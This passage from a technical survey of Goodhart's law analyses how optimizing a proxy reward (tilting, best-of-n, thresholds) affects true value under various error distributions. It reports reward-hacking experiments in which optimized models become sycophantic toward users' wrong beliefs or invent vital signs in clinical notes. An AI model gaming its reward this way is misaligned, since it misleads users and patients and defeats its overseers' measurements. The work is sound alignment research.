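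For light-tailed errors, clipping limits the gain in true value and has little benefit. It makes more sense when the error is heavy-tailed, though Kwa and colleagues warn that it can introduce errors of its own. In their example, a stock-trading agent's profits are heavy-tailed, and if they are clipped in training, the agent is penalized no more for an enormous loss than for a very large one.

### Bounded true value

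In many tasks, quality has a natural limit, so true value V is bounded. The proof of Theorem 4 also covers this case, but it leads to a different conclusion, that the mean of V rises toward its maximum as β falls to zero. If the error is unbounded, it keeps growing, and the real share tends to zero even though the policy's outputs become as good as they can be. A low real share therefore does not reliably indicate failure in these tasks.

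The simplest case is an answer that is either correct (V = 1) or incorrect (V = 0). Suppose that the reference policy answers correctly 20 percent of the time. Tilting with strength λ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(λ), so the success rate becomes

$$\frac{0.2\,e^{\lambda}}{0.8 + 0.2\,e^{\lambda}}.$$

At β = 0.5 the odds of success rise from 1:4 to 7.39:4, a success rate of 65 percent. Dymetman derives this formula for a perfect verifier. By the factorization, it also holds for a judge that adds independent Gaussian noise to the correct score, however large the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 3, the judge scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one only 59 percent of the time, but the optimal policy at β = 0.5 still succeeds 65 percent of the time.

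The noise affects the KL divergence in the usual way. The table compares a perfect verifier with a judge whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| β | Correct answers | KL divergence, perfect verifier | KL divergence, noisy judge | Real share, noisy judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.1 | 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.5 | 14 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.6 | 52 | 7% |

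With a perfect verifier, the divergence never exceeds −log 0.2, or 1.6 nats. With the noisy judge, it keeps growing after nearly all the answers are correct, and all further gain is error. At 0.47 nats, the success rate is 38 percent with the noisy judge, compared with 65 percent with the perfect verifier. The real share starts at 14 percent, rises while the variance of V grows toward its peak at a success rate of one half, and falls once most answers are correct.

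If the error and true value are both bounded, true value's share of the total gain tends to a limit between zero and one. If the error is +1 or −1 instead of Gaussian noise, true value can gain at most 0.8 and the error at most 1, so the limit is 0.8/1.8, or about 44 percent.

Dymetman argues that developers should choose a target success rate and derive β from it, because the same β has very different effects on different starting models. Reaching a 90 percent success rate requires β = 0.23 if the reference policy succeeds 10 percent of the time, 0.28 if it succeeds 20 percent of the time, and 0.45 if it succeeds half of the time. Independent noise in the judge doesn't change these values.

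Real training can depart from the formula, however. Dymetman argues that a network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, and that at small β the objective then favors policies that repeat a few correct outputs. In his example, a three-token sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, but the policy's last token can depend only on the middle one. At β = 0.2 the trained policy put 97 percent of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on one. The factorization assumes a policy that can raise the probability of all correct outputs equally, whatever their errors. For a policy this limited, the errors on the few outputs it can favor would affect the result.

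Some algorithms also change the strength of the tilt. GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards that the current policy receives for the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes the effect for correct-or-incorrect rewards when each round of training reaches its optimum. With a base success rate of 20 percent, the standard deviation is 0.4, so β = 0.5 acts like β = 0.2 in the first round and the success rate rises to 97 percent. Later rounds push it closer to 100 percent, because the standard deviation shrinks as more of the answers receive the same reward.

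With a noisy judge, the same normalization reduces the true gain, even if the error is independent and β is fixed. The noise increases the standard deviation, so the algorithm divides the difference between correct and incorrect answers by a larger number. In Mroueh's recursion with Gaussian noise added to the reward, the success rate at β = 0.5 settles at about 60 percent if the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and at 33 percent if it has a standard deviation of 3.

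## Best-of-n and threshold selection compared with tilting

A developer can optimize a proxy without training the model. Best-of-n draws n outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Threshold selection draws outputs until one has a proxy reward above some level t, which is equivalent to drawing at random from all outputs with U > t. Kwa and colleagues suggest that threshold selection could model a satisficing agent, which takes any action it finds acceptable. With independent Gaussian value and error, both methods have the same real share as tilting, but the three differ in how much they gain per nat and in the tail conditions they need.

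### The KL divergence of best-of-n

Let w be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score below a given output. If the proxy reward has a continuous distribution, w is uniform between 0 and 1 for a random output. The best of n draws has a rank below w only if all n draws do, which has probability wⁿ. Its rank therefore has density nw^(n−1), and this is also the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an output's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor:

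$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n w^{n-1} \log\left(n w^{n-1}\right) dw = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the base policy does not depend on the shape of the reward distribution. For best-of-100 it is 3.62 nats, whether the rewards are Gaussian or so heavy-tailed that no tilt exists.

For years, papers treated the formula log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between best-of-n and the reference policy. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that it is only an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. Their simplest example has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so extra draws soon have almost no effect. The divergence stays below log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

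The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely output. For n = 100 and long responses that each have a probability below one in a billion, this is less than 0.00002 nats. For multiple-choice answers, the formula can be badly wrong. Beirami and colleagues assumed that no two outputs have the same score. Mroueh extended the upper bound to tied scores with a different proof. It writes the rewards as a function of exponential variables and uses the fact that applying the same function to two variables cannot increase the divergence between them. The formula also overstates how far best-of-n has moved when scores are tied, which is common with judges that give whole-number scores.

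### Gains at the same divergence

The best of 100 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 2.51. This selection has a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, at which the square-root limit is 2.69. Tilting attains that limit, so best-of-100 achieves 93 percent of the maximum. Threshold selection with the same divergence keeps the top 2.7 percent of outputs, which average 2.31. The table gives the same comparison for other values of n.

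| n | KL divergence (nats) | Gain from tilting | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 3.08 |
| 65,536 | 10.09 | 4.49 | 4.29 | 4.16 |

The order follows from how each method weights high-scoring outputs. Tilting keeps raising an output's weight as its score increases. Under best-of-n the weight levels off at n, and under a threshold every output that passes gets the same weight. All three gains grow like √(2·KL), so the relative differences between them shrink as optimization gets stronger.

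A developer who wants to limit samples rather than KL divergence might still prefer a threshold. Setting t = 2.15 gives the same average gain as best-of-100, 2.51, but takes only 63 draws on average. The threshold's KL divergence is 4.15 nats, compared with 3.62 for best-of-100 and 3.14 for a tilt with the same gain.

Another common measure, the win rate, is less useful for strong optimization. Beirami and colleagues show that a best-of-n output beats a fresh draw from the reference policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The win rate equals this bound when there are no ties, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest. It is already 99 percent at n = 100, so it rises by less than one percentage point as n grows to 65,536, while the average score rises from 2.51 to 4.29.

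### Tilting with a limited number of samples

Developers can also approximate a tilt by sampling. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) analyzes soft best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the reference policy and picks one with probability proportional to exp(U/β). The result approaches the exact tilt as N grows with β fixed, and becomes ordinary best-of-N as β goes to zero with N fixed.

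At a fixed N, no value of β gives a large gain. Any rule that returns one of N draws can return a particular output only if that output is among the draws, and the probability of this is at most N times its reference probability. The log-ratio of the new policy to the reference policy is therefore never above log N, and neither is the KL divergence. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian, the square-root limit then gives

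$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}[U] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\log N}.$$

The same argument applied to a sub-Gaussian true value limits its gain to σ_V√(2 log N), however good the proxy is.

For a Gaussian reward, the exact tilt gains σ²/β. Soft best-of-N needs at least exp(σ²/(2β²)) samples to match this on average, which is the exponential of the tilt's KL divergence. With σ = 1, that means at least 8 samples at β = 0.5, about 3,000 at β = 0.25 and 5 × 10²¹ at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 the exact tilt gains 10, but soft best-of-N with a million samples can gain at most 5.26 on average, and always picking the best sample gains 4.86.

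The same limit applies to estimating the tilted mean from N weighted draws, even if no output is picked, because the weighted average equals the expected score of soft best-of-N on those draws. An unusually high set of draws can exceed the limit, but rarely by much. The best of a million Gaussian draws exceeds it by more than one standard deviation about once in 5,000 attempts.

When rewards lie between 0 and R, Aminian and colleagues prove a bound that also depends on β:

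$$\mathrm{KL} \;\le\; \log N - \log\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-R/\beta}\right).$$

For R = 1, β = 0.5 and N = 100, the bound is 1.94 nats, well below log 100 = 4.61. As β goes to zero, the bound rises to log N, which is slightly weaker than the best-of-N formula.

Reinforcement learning can exceed these limits because it draws new samples from the updated policy. After training raises the mean score by 2, samples that were rare under the reference policy are common, and the next round can use them to improve the policy further.

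### Why true value grows under high thresholds

For a Gaussian value and error, the linear conditional mean already implies that E[V | U > t] grows without limit as the threshold rises. Theorem 6 of Kwa and colleagues covers many other distributions. Suppose that V and X are independent, that V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \frac{P(X > t+1)}{P(X > t)} = 0.$$

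Then E[V | U > t] goes to infinity as t does.

The condition requires the ratio P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) to approach zero as t grows. For a standard Gaussian error, the ratio is 0.32 at t = 0, 0.06 at t = 2 and 0.003 at t = 5. For an exponential error with rate 1, it is 0.37 at every t ≥ 0, so the theorem does not apply.

To prove the theorem, pick any level c and compare the outputs with V below c to those with V above c + 1. An output with true value v passes the threshold if its error exceeds t − v. For the low group this has probability at most P(X > t − c), and for the high group it has probability at least P(X > t − c − 1). Let p be the probability that V exceeds c + 1, which is positive because V has no upper limit. Then

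$$\frac{P(V < c \mid U > t)}{P(V > c+1 \mid U > t)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\cdot\frac{P(X > t-c)}{P(X > t-c-1)}.$$

By assumption the right-hand side goes to zero, so the low group becomes negligible next to the high group.

Selection does not lower the low group's average, even if some of its values are extremely negative, because outputs with higher true value within that group are more likely to pass. The group's average after selection is therefore at least q = E[V | V < c], its average before selection. This puts it at most c − q below c, while every output in the high group is at least 1 above c and the outputs in between are not below c. Once the ratio of low-group to high-group outputs among those selected is below 1/(c − q), the average of V among the selected outputs exceeds c. Since c was arbitrary, this average grows without limit.

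The result extends to best-of-n when scores are continuous. Given that the second-highest of n scores is t, the highest is distributed like a random score above t. Best-of-n is therefore threshold selection with a random threshold that rises without limit as n grows. Selecting above a low threshold never reduces the mean of an independent V, so occasional low thresholds don't prevent the mean of V under best-of-n from going to infinity too.

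### Conditions compared with those for tilting

Theorem 6 assumes less about the true value V than the corresponding result for tilting. A tilt exists at every β only if both V and X have super-exponentially light tails, whereas a threshold requires only that V have a finite mean. For example, if P(V > v) falls like 1/v³, no tilt exists at any β, but threshold selection still works. It works very well when the error is Gaussian, because nearly all extreme scores then come from extreme values of V.

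Theorem 6, however, requires slightly more of the error than a tail lighter than every exponential. Kwa and colleagues note that its ratio condition implies such a tail and also rules out large jumps in how the tail decays. An artificial example shows why jumps matter. Let the error X take only the values 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−x²), and let V be non-negative with P(V > v) = exp(1 − eᵛ), which has a mean of 0.60. At t = 13, nearly all selected outputs have an error of 8 and a true value above 5. At t = 14, an error of 16 is far more likely than an error of 8 with a true value above 6, so nearly all selected outputs have an error of 16 and the mean of V falls back to 0.60. The mean falls back in the same way before every later power of two, so E[V | U > t] does not tend to infinity. Tilting on the same proxy raises the mean of V steadily and without limit,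 because it acts on V and X separately.

If the error X never exceeds b, every output that passes the threshold t has V > t − b. The conclusion therefore follows directly, even though the ratio eventually becomes 0/0.

### When more selection never hurts

Theorem 6 describes a limit and does not establish whether true value can fall along the way. Bradley Efron's 1965 theorem rules this out for many distributions. If V and X are independent and both have log-concave densities (densities whose logarithm is concave), then E[V | U = u] never decreases as u increases. Gaussian, uniform, exponential and Laplace densities are all log-concave, as is every density proportional to exp(−|x|^p/p) with p ≥ 1.

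Saumard and Wellner (2017), in *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on $\mathbb{R}^2$*, give a new proof and observe that only one of the densities has to be log-concave for the other variable to rise with the sum. For true value, that density is the error's. A short argument explains why. Among outputs with score u, the density of V at v is proportional to p_V(v)·p_X(u − v). Moving to a higher score u′ multiplies this density by

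$$\frac{p_X(u'-v)}{p_X(u-v)},$$

up to a constant. If p_X is log-concave, this factor never decreases as v increases. The move therefore shifts weight toward higher true values, whatever the distribution of V.

Lowering β, raising t and increasing n all shift the distribution of scores upward. When the error is log-concave, none of these changes can reduce the mean of V. The mean can still level off, for example when the error is exponential.

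Without log-concavity, best-of-n can do worse as n increases, even if the error is bounded and independent of true value. Suppose the true value V is a standard Gaussian and the proxy equals V except on one output in 1,000, chosen independently of V, which it overrates by 10. Best-of-100 seldom draws an overrated output, and its average true value is 2.3. At n = 1,000 the sample usually contains one or a few, and one of them almost always has the highest score, so the average falls to 1.4. At n = 5,000 it is 1.1. The average recovers only when the sample contains many overrated outputs to select among, and it reaches 2.5 at n = 100,000. Under the exact tilt, the mean of V is 1/β for every β, so there is no such dip.

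The dip comes from a second peak in the error density, which a tail condition does not rule out. So a developer who sees true value fall as n increases can't conclude that the error is heavy-tailed or depends on true value.

### A synthetic test of best-of-n

Kwa and colleagues tested best-of-n on artificial data, drawing V and X independently from chosen distributions. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and X a standard deviation of 1, reasoning that true value usually accounts for most of a proxy's variance. They varied n from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials.

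With Gaussian error, the true value of the selected output rose steadily with n. When V is also Gaussian, the reliability is 0.8 and the proxy has a standard deviation of √5, so the theory predicts an average true value of 0.8 × √5 times the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. That is 4.5 at n = 100 and 7.7 at n = 65,536, where selecting on true value itself would give 8.6. At the largest n, an average over 100 trials has a standard error of about 0.1 and each doubling of n adds nearly 0.3, so the trend should be visible above the noise.

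In other runs, V had a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, whose tail falls like a power law. With Gaussian error, true value again rose steadily, as Theorem 6 predicts. With heavy-tailed errors, true value usually rose at first, then began to fall when n reached about 100 to 1,000. With the most extreme error distribution, it never rose significantly above zero.

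## When the error depends on the true value

If the error depends on the true value V, stronger optimization can make outputs worse even when all the noise is Gaussian. As the tilt strengthens, the mean of V rises when V's covariance with the proxy reward under the current policy is positive and falls when it is negative, and this sign can change during training. Light tails still limit the damage, because if the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_X², the mean of V can fall by at most σ_X²/(2β), however the error depends on V.

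### The covariance rule

Write a subscript λ for averages under the policy tilted with strength λ = 1/β. The mean of V is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V e^{\lambda U}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda U}]}.$$

Differentiating with the quotient rule, as for the mean of a single tilted variable, gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[V] = \mathbb{E}_\lambda[VU] - \mathbb{E}_\lambda[V]\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[U] = \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V, U).$$

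Since U = V + X, the covariance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V,U) = \mathrm{Var}_\lambda(V) + \mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(V,X).$$

If the error is independent of true value, the second part is zero at every λ, so true value never falls. With a dependent error, true value falls when Cov(V, X) is below −Var(V). Error then drops by more than one unit, on average, for each extra unit of true value, so better outputs tend to score lower. The proxy reward never falls, and *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that it can keep rising while true value stalls or declines.

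A similar derivative compares the proxy with a perfect one at the same β. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) follows a path of rewards from the true reward to the fitted one, which in the notation used here is V + sX, with s going from 0 to 1. The mean of V changes along this path at the rate Cov(V, X)/β, where the covariance is under the policy tilted on V + sX. Going from the true reward to the fitted one therefore changes the mean of V by the average of this covariance over the path, divided by β.

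When optimization is weak, only the covariance under the reference policy matters. Sargood and colleagues use this to give a guarantee that doesn't require independence. Let μ be the best prediction of V from the available proxies. A sufficiently weak tilt raises true value if, after removing any constant offset, the root-mean-square difference between the score being optimized and μ is less than the standard deviation of μ. This holds even if μ leaves much of the variation in V unexplained. But the guarantee covers only the first small step, and the covariance can be quite different as optimization gets stronger.

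### Correlated Gaussian errors

If V and X are jointly Gaussian with covariance c, tilting moves their means and leaves their variances and covariance unchanged. Cov(V, U) is then σ_V² + c at every λ, and the covariance rule gives

$$\text{gain in } V = \frac{\sigma_V^2 + c}{\beta}, \qquad \text{gain in } X = \frac{\sigma_X^2 + c}{\beta}.$$

The real share is (σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c), which equals the reliability when c = 0. True value falls if c < −σ_V². The table shows the effect of c for β = 1, σ_V = 1 and σ_X = 2. The last column applies the arcsine formula to the correlation between V and U.

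| Covariance c | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true value | KL divergence (nats) | Accuracy on random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 | 77% |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 65% |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| −1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 38% |
| −2 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0% |

A positive covariance means the proxy overrates good outputs and underrates bad ones. This increases the true gain at a fixed β, because it acts like stretching the scale of V. A negative covariance isn't always harmful either. A calibrated proxy has c = −σ_X², and its true gain equals the gain in proxy reward.

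In a jointly Gaussian model, a developer can detect a harmful proxy before training. Optimization lowers true value only if V and U are negatively correlated under the reference policy, and such a proxy ranks fewer than half of random pairs correctly. True value also can't rise first and fall later, because optimization doesn't change the covariance.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, analyze the same model under threshold selection. They prove that the mean of V among outputs with U > t grows like t(σ_V² + c)/(σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c), and conclude that dependence does not change the outcome when value and error are both light-tailed. But they assume that σ_V is larger than σ_X. Because the covariance c can't exceed σ_V·σ_X in magnitude, this assumption keeps c above −σ_V² and excludes every case in which true value falls. Their conclusion also rests on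 joint normality, a much stronger condition than light tails.

They also prove that the correlation between V and U among the selected outputs goes to zero as t rises. They call this "benign" because V keeps growing. The correlation falls because the selected scores cluster just above the threshold. With σ_V = 2, σ_X = 1 and c = 0, the correlation is 0.89 over all outputs and 0.37 among those that score more than 10 above average. The scores in that top group have a standard deviation of only 0.44, while V still has a standard deviation of 0.89 among outputs with the same score. Under a tilt the scores don't cluster, and the correlation stays at 0.89 for every β. A falling correlation among top-scoring outputs is therefore weak evidence that optimization has stopped working.

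### Noise that differs between outputs

True value can rise and then collapse only if the covariance changes as the policy moves. Such a change can happen when a proxy is noisier on some outputs than on others. Suppose that 99 percent of the reference policy's outputs are ordinary, with V = 0 and a mean-zero Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The other 1 percent are bad, with V = −2 and a mean-zero Gaussian error of standard deviation 2. If we draw one output of each kind, the proxy ranks the ordinary one higher 81 percent of the time.

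Tilting multiplies the total probability of the ordinary outputs by exp(λ²/2) and that of the bad ones by exp(−2λ + 2λ²), up to a common factor. The odds of a bad output are therefore

$$\frac{1}{99}\; e^{-2\lambda + 1.5\lambda^2}.$$

The lower true value contributes a linear term that reduces the odds, but the larger error variance contributes a quadratic term that eventually outweighs it.

| λ | β | Mean proxy reward | Bad outputs | Mean true value | KL divergence (nats) |
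|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no tilt | −0.02 | 1% | −0.02 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.6% | −0.01 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 7% | −0.14 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 4.9 | 45% | −0.89 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 9.6 | 95% | −1.90 | 21 |

The turning point follows from the covariance rule. Under the tilted policy, ordinary outputs have a mean score of λ and bad ones a mean score of 4λ − 2. Because there are only two levels of true value, the covariance of V and U is positive as long as the ordinary outputs have the higher mean score. The two means are equal at λ = 2/3, so true value peaks there. Beyond that point, bad outputs have the higher mean score, and any further increase in λ lowers true value.

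Ordinary checks would probably miss this problem. A labeled sample of 1,000 outputs would contain about ten bad ones, with a mean score of −2, so the proxy would look useful. The problem appears only at high scores. About 14 percent of outputs that score exactly 4 are bad, as are 99 percent of those that score 6, but only about one in 22,000 outputs from the reference policy scores above 4.

The optimization method also matters here, unlike in the independent Gaussian case. At 3.6 nats, best-of-100 returns a bad output 1.4 percent of the time and a tilt does so 14 percent of the time, because only the tilt keeps increasing the weight of the rare outputs with enormous scores.

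The same can happen with bounded rewards. In a toy example from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the proxy reward x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), scaled to a maximum of 1. The true reward rises with the proxy up to x = 12/13, then drops to zero at x = 1. Its mean is 0.19 without selection, 0.68 for best-of-12, 0.27 for best-of-100 and 0.03 for best-of-1,000. The paper calls the point where the mean true reward starts to fall the hacking threshold.

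Dandapanthula and colleagues produced a large loss using a language model as the judge. Another model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, choosing between the correct answer and the user's answer. The judge had instructions to reward agreement with the user, so the answers it overrated were the wrong ones. The error rate rose from 3.1 percent for the starting model to 37.7 percent for the exact tilt at β = 0.25.

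The same experiment shows why labeling answers drawn from the reference policy doesn't fix such a judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues replaced the judge's score with the true one wherever they had a label. After 256 labels on answers from the reference policy, the optimized model was still wrong more than 33 percent of the time, because 97 percent of the labels had gone to correct answers. They then drew answers from a distribution that gives extra weight to those an optimized model might favor if the judge's scores were somewhat different. Half of these labels went to wrong answers, and after 256 labels the error rate was 2.1 percent.

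In a second experiment, they trained a model to write clinical notes, with a judge that rewarded complete documentation. Some notes contained invented vital signs that the doctor and patient had never mentioned, and the judge overrated these notes. The researchers had the judge's scoring instructions rewritten using eight labeled notes. When those eight notes came from the starting model, training raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6 to 19.8 percent, and a stronger model's rating of overall quality fell from 0.65 to 0.56. When they came from the alternative distribution, the share was 1.0 percent after training and the quality rating rose slightly, to 0.66. The policy in this experiment came from actual training rather than the tilt formula, so the problem isn't limited to idealized optimization.

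### Errors that average zero at every true value

The unequal-noise example has an unbiased error, meaning that E[X | V = v] = 0 for every v. One might hope that this condition, together with light tails, could replace independence in the theorems on rising true value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. V is a standard Gaussian. If V lies between −1 and 1, the error is Gaussian with variance 4, and otherwise it is zero. They state that

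$$\lim_{t\to\infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid U \ge t] = 0.$$

The limit is actually 1. For a large threshold t, an output with V outside the interval passes only if V itself exceeds t, which has a probability of roughly exp(−t²/2). An output inside the interval needs an error of t − V, which is far more likely because the error's standard deviation is 2. Nearly all selected outputs therefore come from inside the interval. Among them, the density at v is approximately proportional to

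$$e^{-v^2/2}\; e^{-(t-v)^2/8} \;\propto\; e^{-5v^2/8}\; e^{tv/4}.$$

The last factor favors higher values of v more strongly as t grows, so the selected outputs concentrate at v = 1, the upper end of the interval. The limit would be 0 if the error inside the interval had a tail so heavy that v did not affect the chance of passing.

As the threshold rises, the mean of V converges to 1 slowly, and it falls before it rises. It is 0.74 among outputs that score above 1, 0.32 among those above 4, 0.57 above 10, and 0.96 above 100. Only about one output in 2 million scores above 10, so in practice a developer would see the decline and little of the recovery.

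The argument of Kwa and colleagues still holds after the correction. With an independent error of variance 4, the mean of V would grow without limit, but removing the error from outputs with extreme true values is enough to keep it bounded. Changing the noisy interval to run from −1 to 0 fixes the example, because the selected outputs then concentrate at the interval's upper end and the mean of V tends to 0.

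Tilting gives a similar result. It multiplies the weight of outputs inside the interval by an extra factor of exp(2λ²), so these outputs dominate once λ is large. The mean of V is 0.46 at β = 1.2, dips to 0.43 at β = 0.7, then rises to 0.63 at β = 0.33 and 0.89 at β = 0.1, again tending to 1. With the independent error, the mean would be 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1.

In the discussion below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the authors draw the worrying lesson from this example that, when true value has a lighter tail than the error, success depends on the proxy overrating the best outputs as much and as often as it overrates mediocre ones. A judge breaks this condition if it becomes more accurate on excellent outputs, even though that would normally count as an improvement.

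The post also sets readers an exercise, to construct an unbiased error for which optimization produces worse results than a random choice. Gaussian noise is enough for this. Let V be a standard Gaussian, and let the error be zero when V is positive and Gaussian with variance |V| when V is negative. The error's tail is lighter than every exponential, since the average of exp(λX) given V = v is at most exp(λ²|v|/2). Tilting multiplies the density of V at v by exp(λv) for positive v and by

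$$e^{(\lambda^2/2 - \lambda)\,|v|}$$

for negative v. At λ = 4 the two factors are mirror images and the mean of V is exactly zero. Below that strength the good outputs win, with a mean of 2.9 at λ = 3. Above it the bad ones do, and the mean is −7.5 at λ = 5. As β goes to zero, the mean of V goes to minus infinity. The reversal is abrupt in terms of β, though not in terms of KL divergence, which is 4.5 nats at λ = 3, 23 at λ = 4 and 122 at λ = 5.

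### How much true value can fall

For a given β, light tails still limit the loss under any dependence. The proof compares the optimal policy with the reference policy, which has a KL divergence of zero. Let K be the divergence of the optimal policy. Since it does at least as well on the penalized objective,

$$(\text{gain in } V) + (\text{gain in } X) \;\ge\; \beta K.$$

The entropy inequality, applied to the error with t = 1/β, limits how much any policy with divergence K can raise the mean of X:

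$$\text{gain in } X \;\le\; \beta K + \beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{(X-\mathbb{E}[X])/\beta}\right].$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first cancels βK and leaves

$$\text{gain in } V \;\ge\; -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{(X-\mathbb{E}[X])/\beta}\right].$$

The right-hand side is finite for every β if the error's tail is super-exponentially light. If the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ_X², the logarithm is at most σ_X²/(2β²), so

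$$\text{loss of true value} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_X^2}{2\beta}.$$

With σ_X = 1, true value can fall by at most 0.5 at β = 1 and by at most 5 at β = 0.1. The proof assumes nothing about V except that the optimal policy exists and V has a mean under it. The bound goes to infinity as β goes to zero, so it doesn't limit the loss under unlimited optimization.

For jointly Gaussian V and X, the largest possible loss is half the bound. The loss is −(σ_V² + c)/β, and c is at least −σ_V·σ_X, so the loss is at most (σ_V·σ_X − σ_V²)/β. This is largest when σ_V = σ_X/2, where it equals σ_X²/(4β). The error is then X = −2V, as in the earlier counterexample to the printed Theorem 4. With σ_V = 1, tilting lowers the mean of V by 1/β, and the bound is 2/β.

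The loss comes closer to the bound when a rare output is badly overrated. Suppose that V and X are both zero except on one output in a million, where V = −17 and X = 34, giving a proxy reward of 17. At β = 1, tilting multiplies the odds of this output by e¹⁷, or about 24 million. The optimal policy then produces it 96 percent of the time and loses 16.3 in true value. The smallest sub-Gaussian parameter for this error is about 42, so the bound is 20.9. For still rarer outputs with proportionally larger errors, the loss can come as close to the bound as we like, so no smaller constant would hold for all sub-Gaussian errors.

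The error in this example has a variance of only 0.001 under the reference policy. For a non-Gaussian error, the sub-Gaussian parameter can be far larger than the variance, and substituting the variance for it makes the bound false. The unequal-noise example shows a milder form of the same problem. Its error has a variance of 1.03, which would give a bound of about 1.5 on the loss at β = 1/3, but the actual loss is 1.9. The correct parameter is 4, the variance of the noisier component, and it gives a bound of 6. A developer who estimates the error's variance from ordinary outputs therefore doesn't know the worst case.

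A different kind of bound uses quantities that are easier to measure. The discussion below *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* cites a theorem from *Correlated Proxies* (2024) that limits the gap between proxy and true reward, given their correlation r under the reference policy and the new policy's chi-squared divergence from it. This divergence, written χ², is the variance, under the reference policy, of the factor by which the new policy changes each output's probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no quantity's mean can shift by more than √χ² standard deviations. The proxy reward, in units of its standard deviation, is r times the standardized true value plus a remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). If the proxy gains s standard deviations, the remainder accounts for at most √((1 − r²)χ²) of this, so

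$$\frac{\text{gain in } V}{\sigma_V} \;\ge\; \frac{s - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

This requires neither independence nor light tails, but it covers only mild optimization. When a tilt shifts a Gaussian proxy reward, χ² equals exp(2·KL) − 1, so it grows exponentially with the KL divergence. For a proxy with r = 0.71, which corresponds to 75 percent accuracy in the Gaussian model, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward up to a KL divergence of 0.63 nats. For r = 0.95, the limit is 1.8 nats. One of the post's authors considers the approach restrictive because a policy with a small χ² can't make any outcome exponentially more likely than it was under the reference policy, so the method is probably useful only when the reference policy is already capable.

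### The dispute over independence

A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* accepts its mathematics but finds it implausible that the error is independent of the true value. People choose a proxy because it tracks what they want in familiar situations, but in other situations it may have no relation to what they want. For example, smiling faces usually indicate happy people, but not in a world full of inanimate copies of human faces. An expert can normally judge a research proposal by reading it, but not if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect such failures to behave at all like independent noise.

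Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, treat this as a separate failure mode, in which selection pushes a system out of the region where the metric was accurate. It is usually called extremal Goodhart, to distinguish it from regressional Goodhart, which independent noise produces. The unequal-noise example is a small model of extremal Goodhart. The 99 percent of outputs that are ordinary make up the familiar region, and the other 1 percent are worse outputs on which the proxy is less accurate.

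The post acknowledges that independence is a strong assumption and that extremal Goodhart is probably the more important problem, but says that earlier work had already formalized it. In a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, for instance, a system with limited resources sacrifices every feature of the world that its objective omits. The post was meant to show that optimization can fail even when the error is independent of true value. Under independence, the worst outcome is to end up no better than the starting point, so ending up below it requires some dependence. The post doesn't model such results because no simple assumption that would produce them came to mind. The Gaussian error with variance |V| for negative V is a fairly simple assumption that does produce them.

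They also defend independence as a toy model. A plan's rating can rise because of properties that make the plan better, such as a solution to a real problem, or because of properties that don't, such as an optimistic tone or sophisticated vocabulary. If the two sets of properties vary independently and their effects add up, the error is independent of true value. Another commenter was not persuaded, and asked in what realistic situations the error would be independent of true value. He argued that without an answer, the advice to seek light-tailed errors is nearly empty, because it relies on some explanation of why the dependence is harmless.

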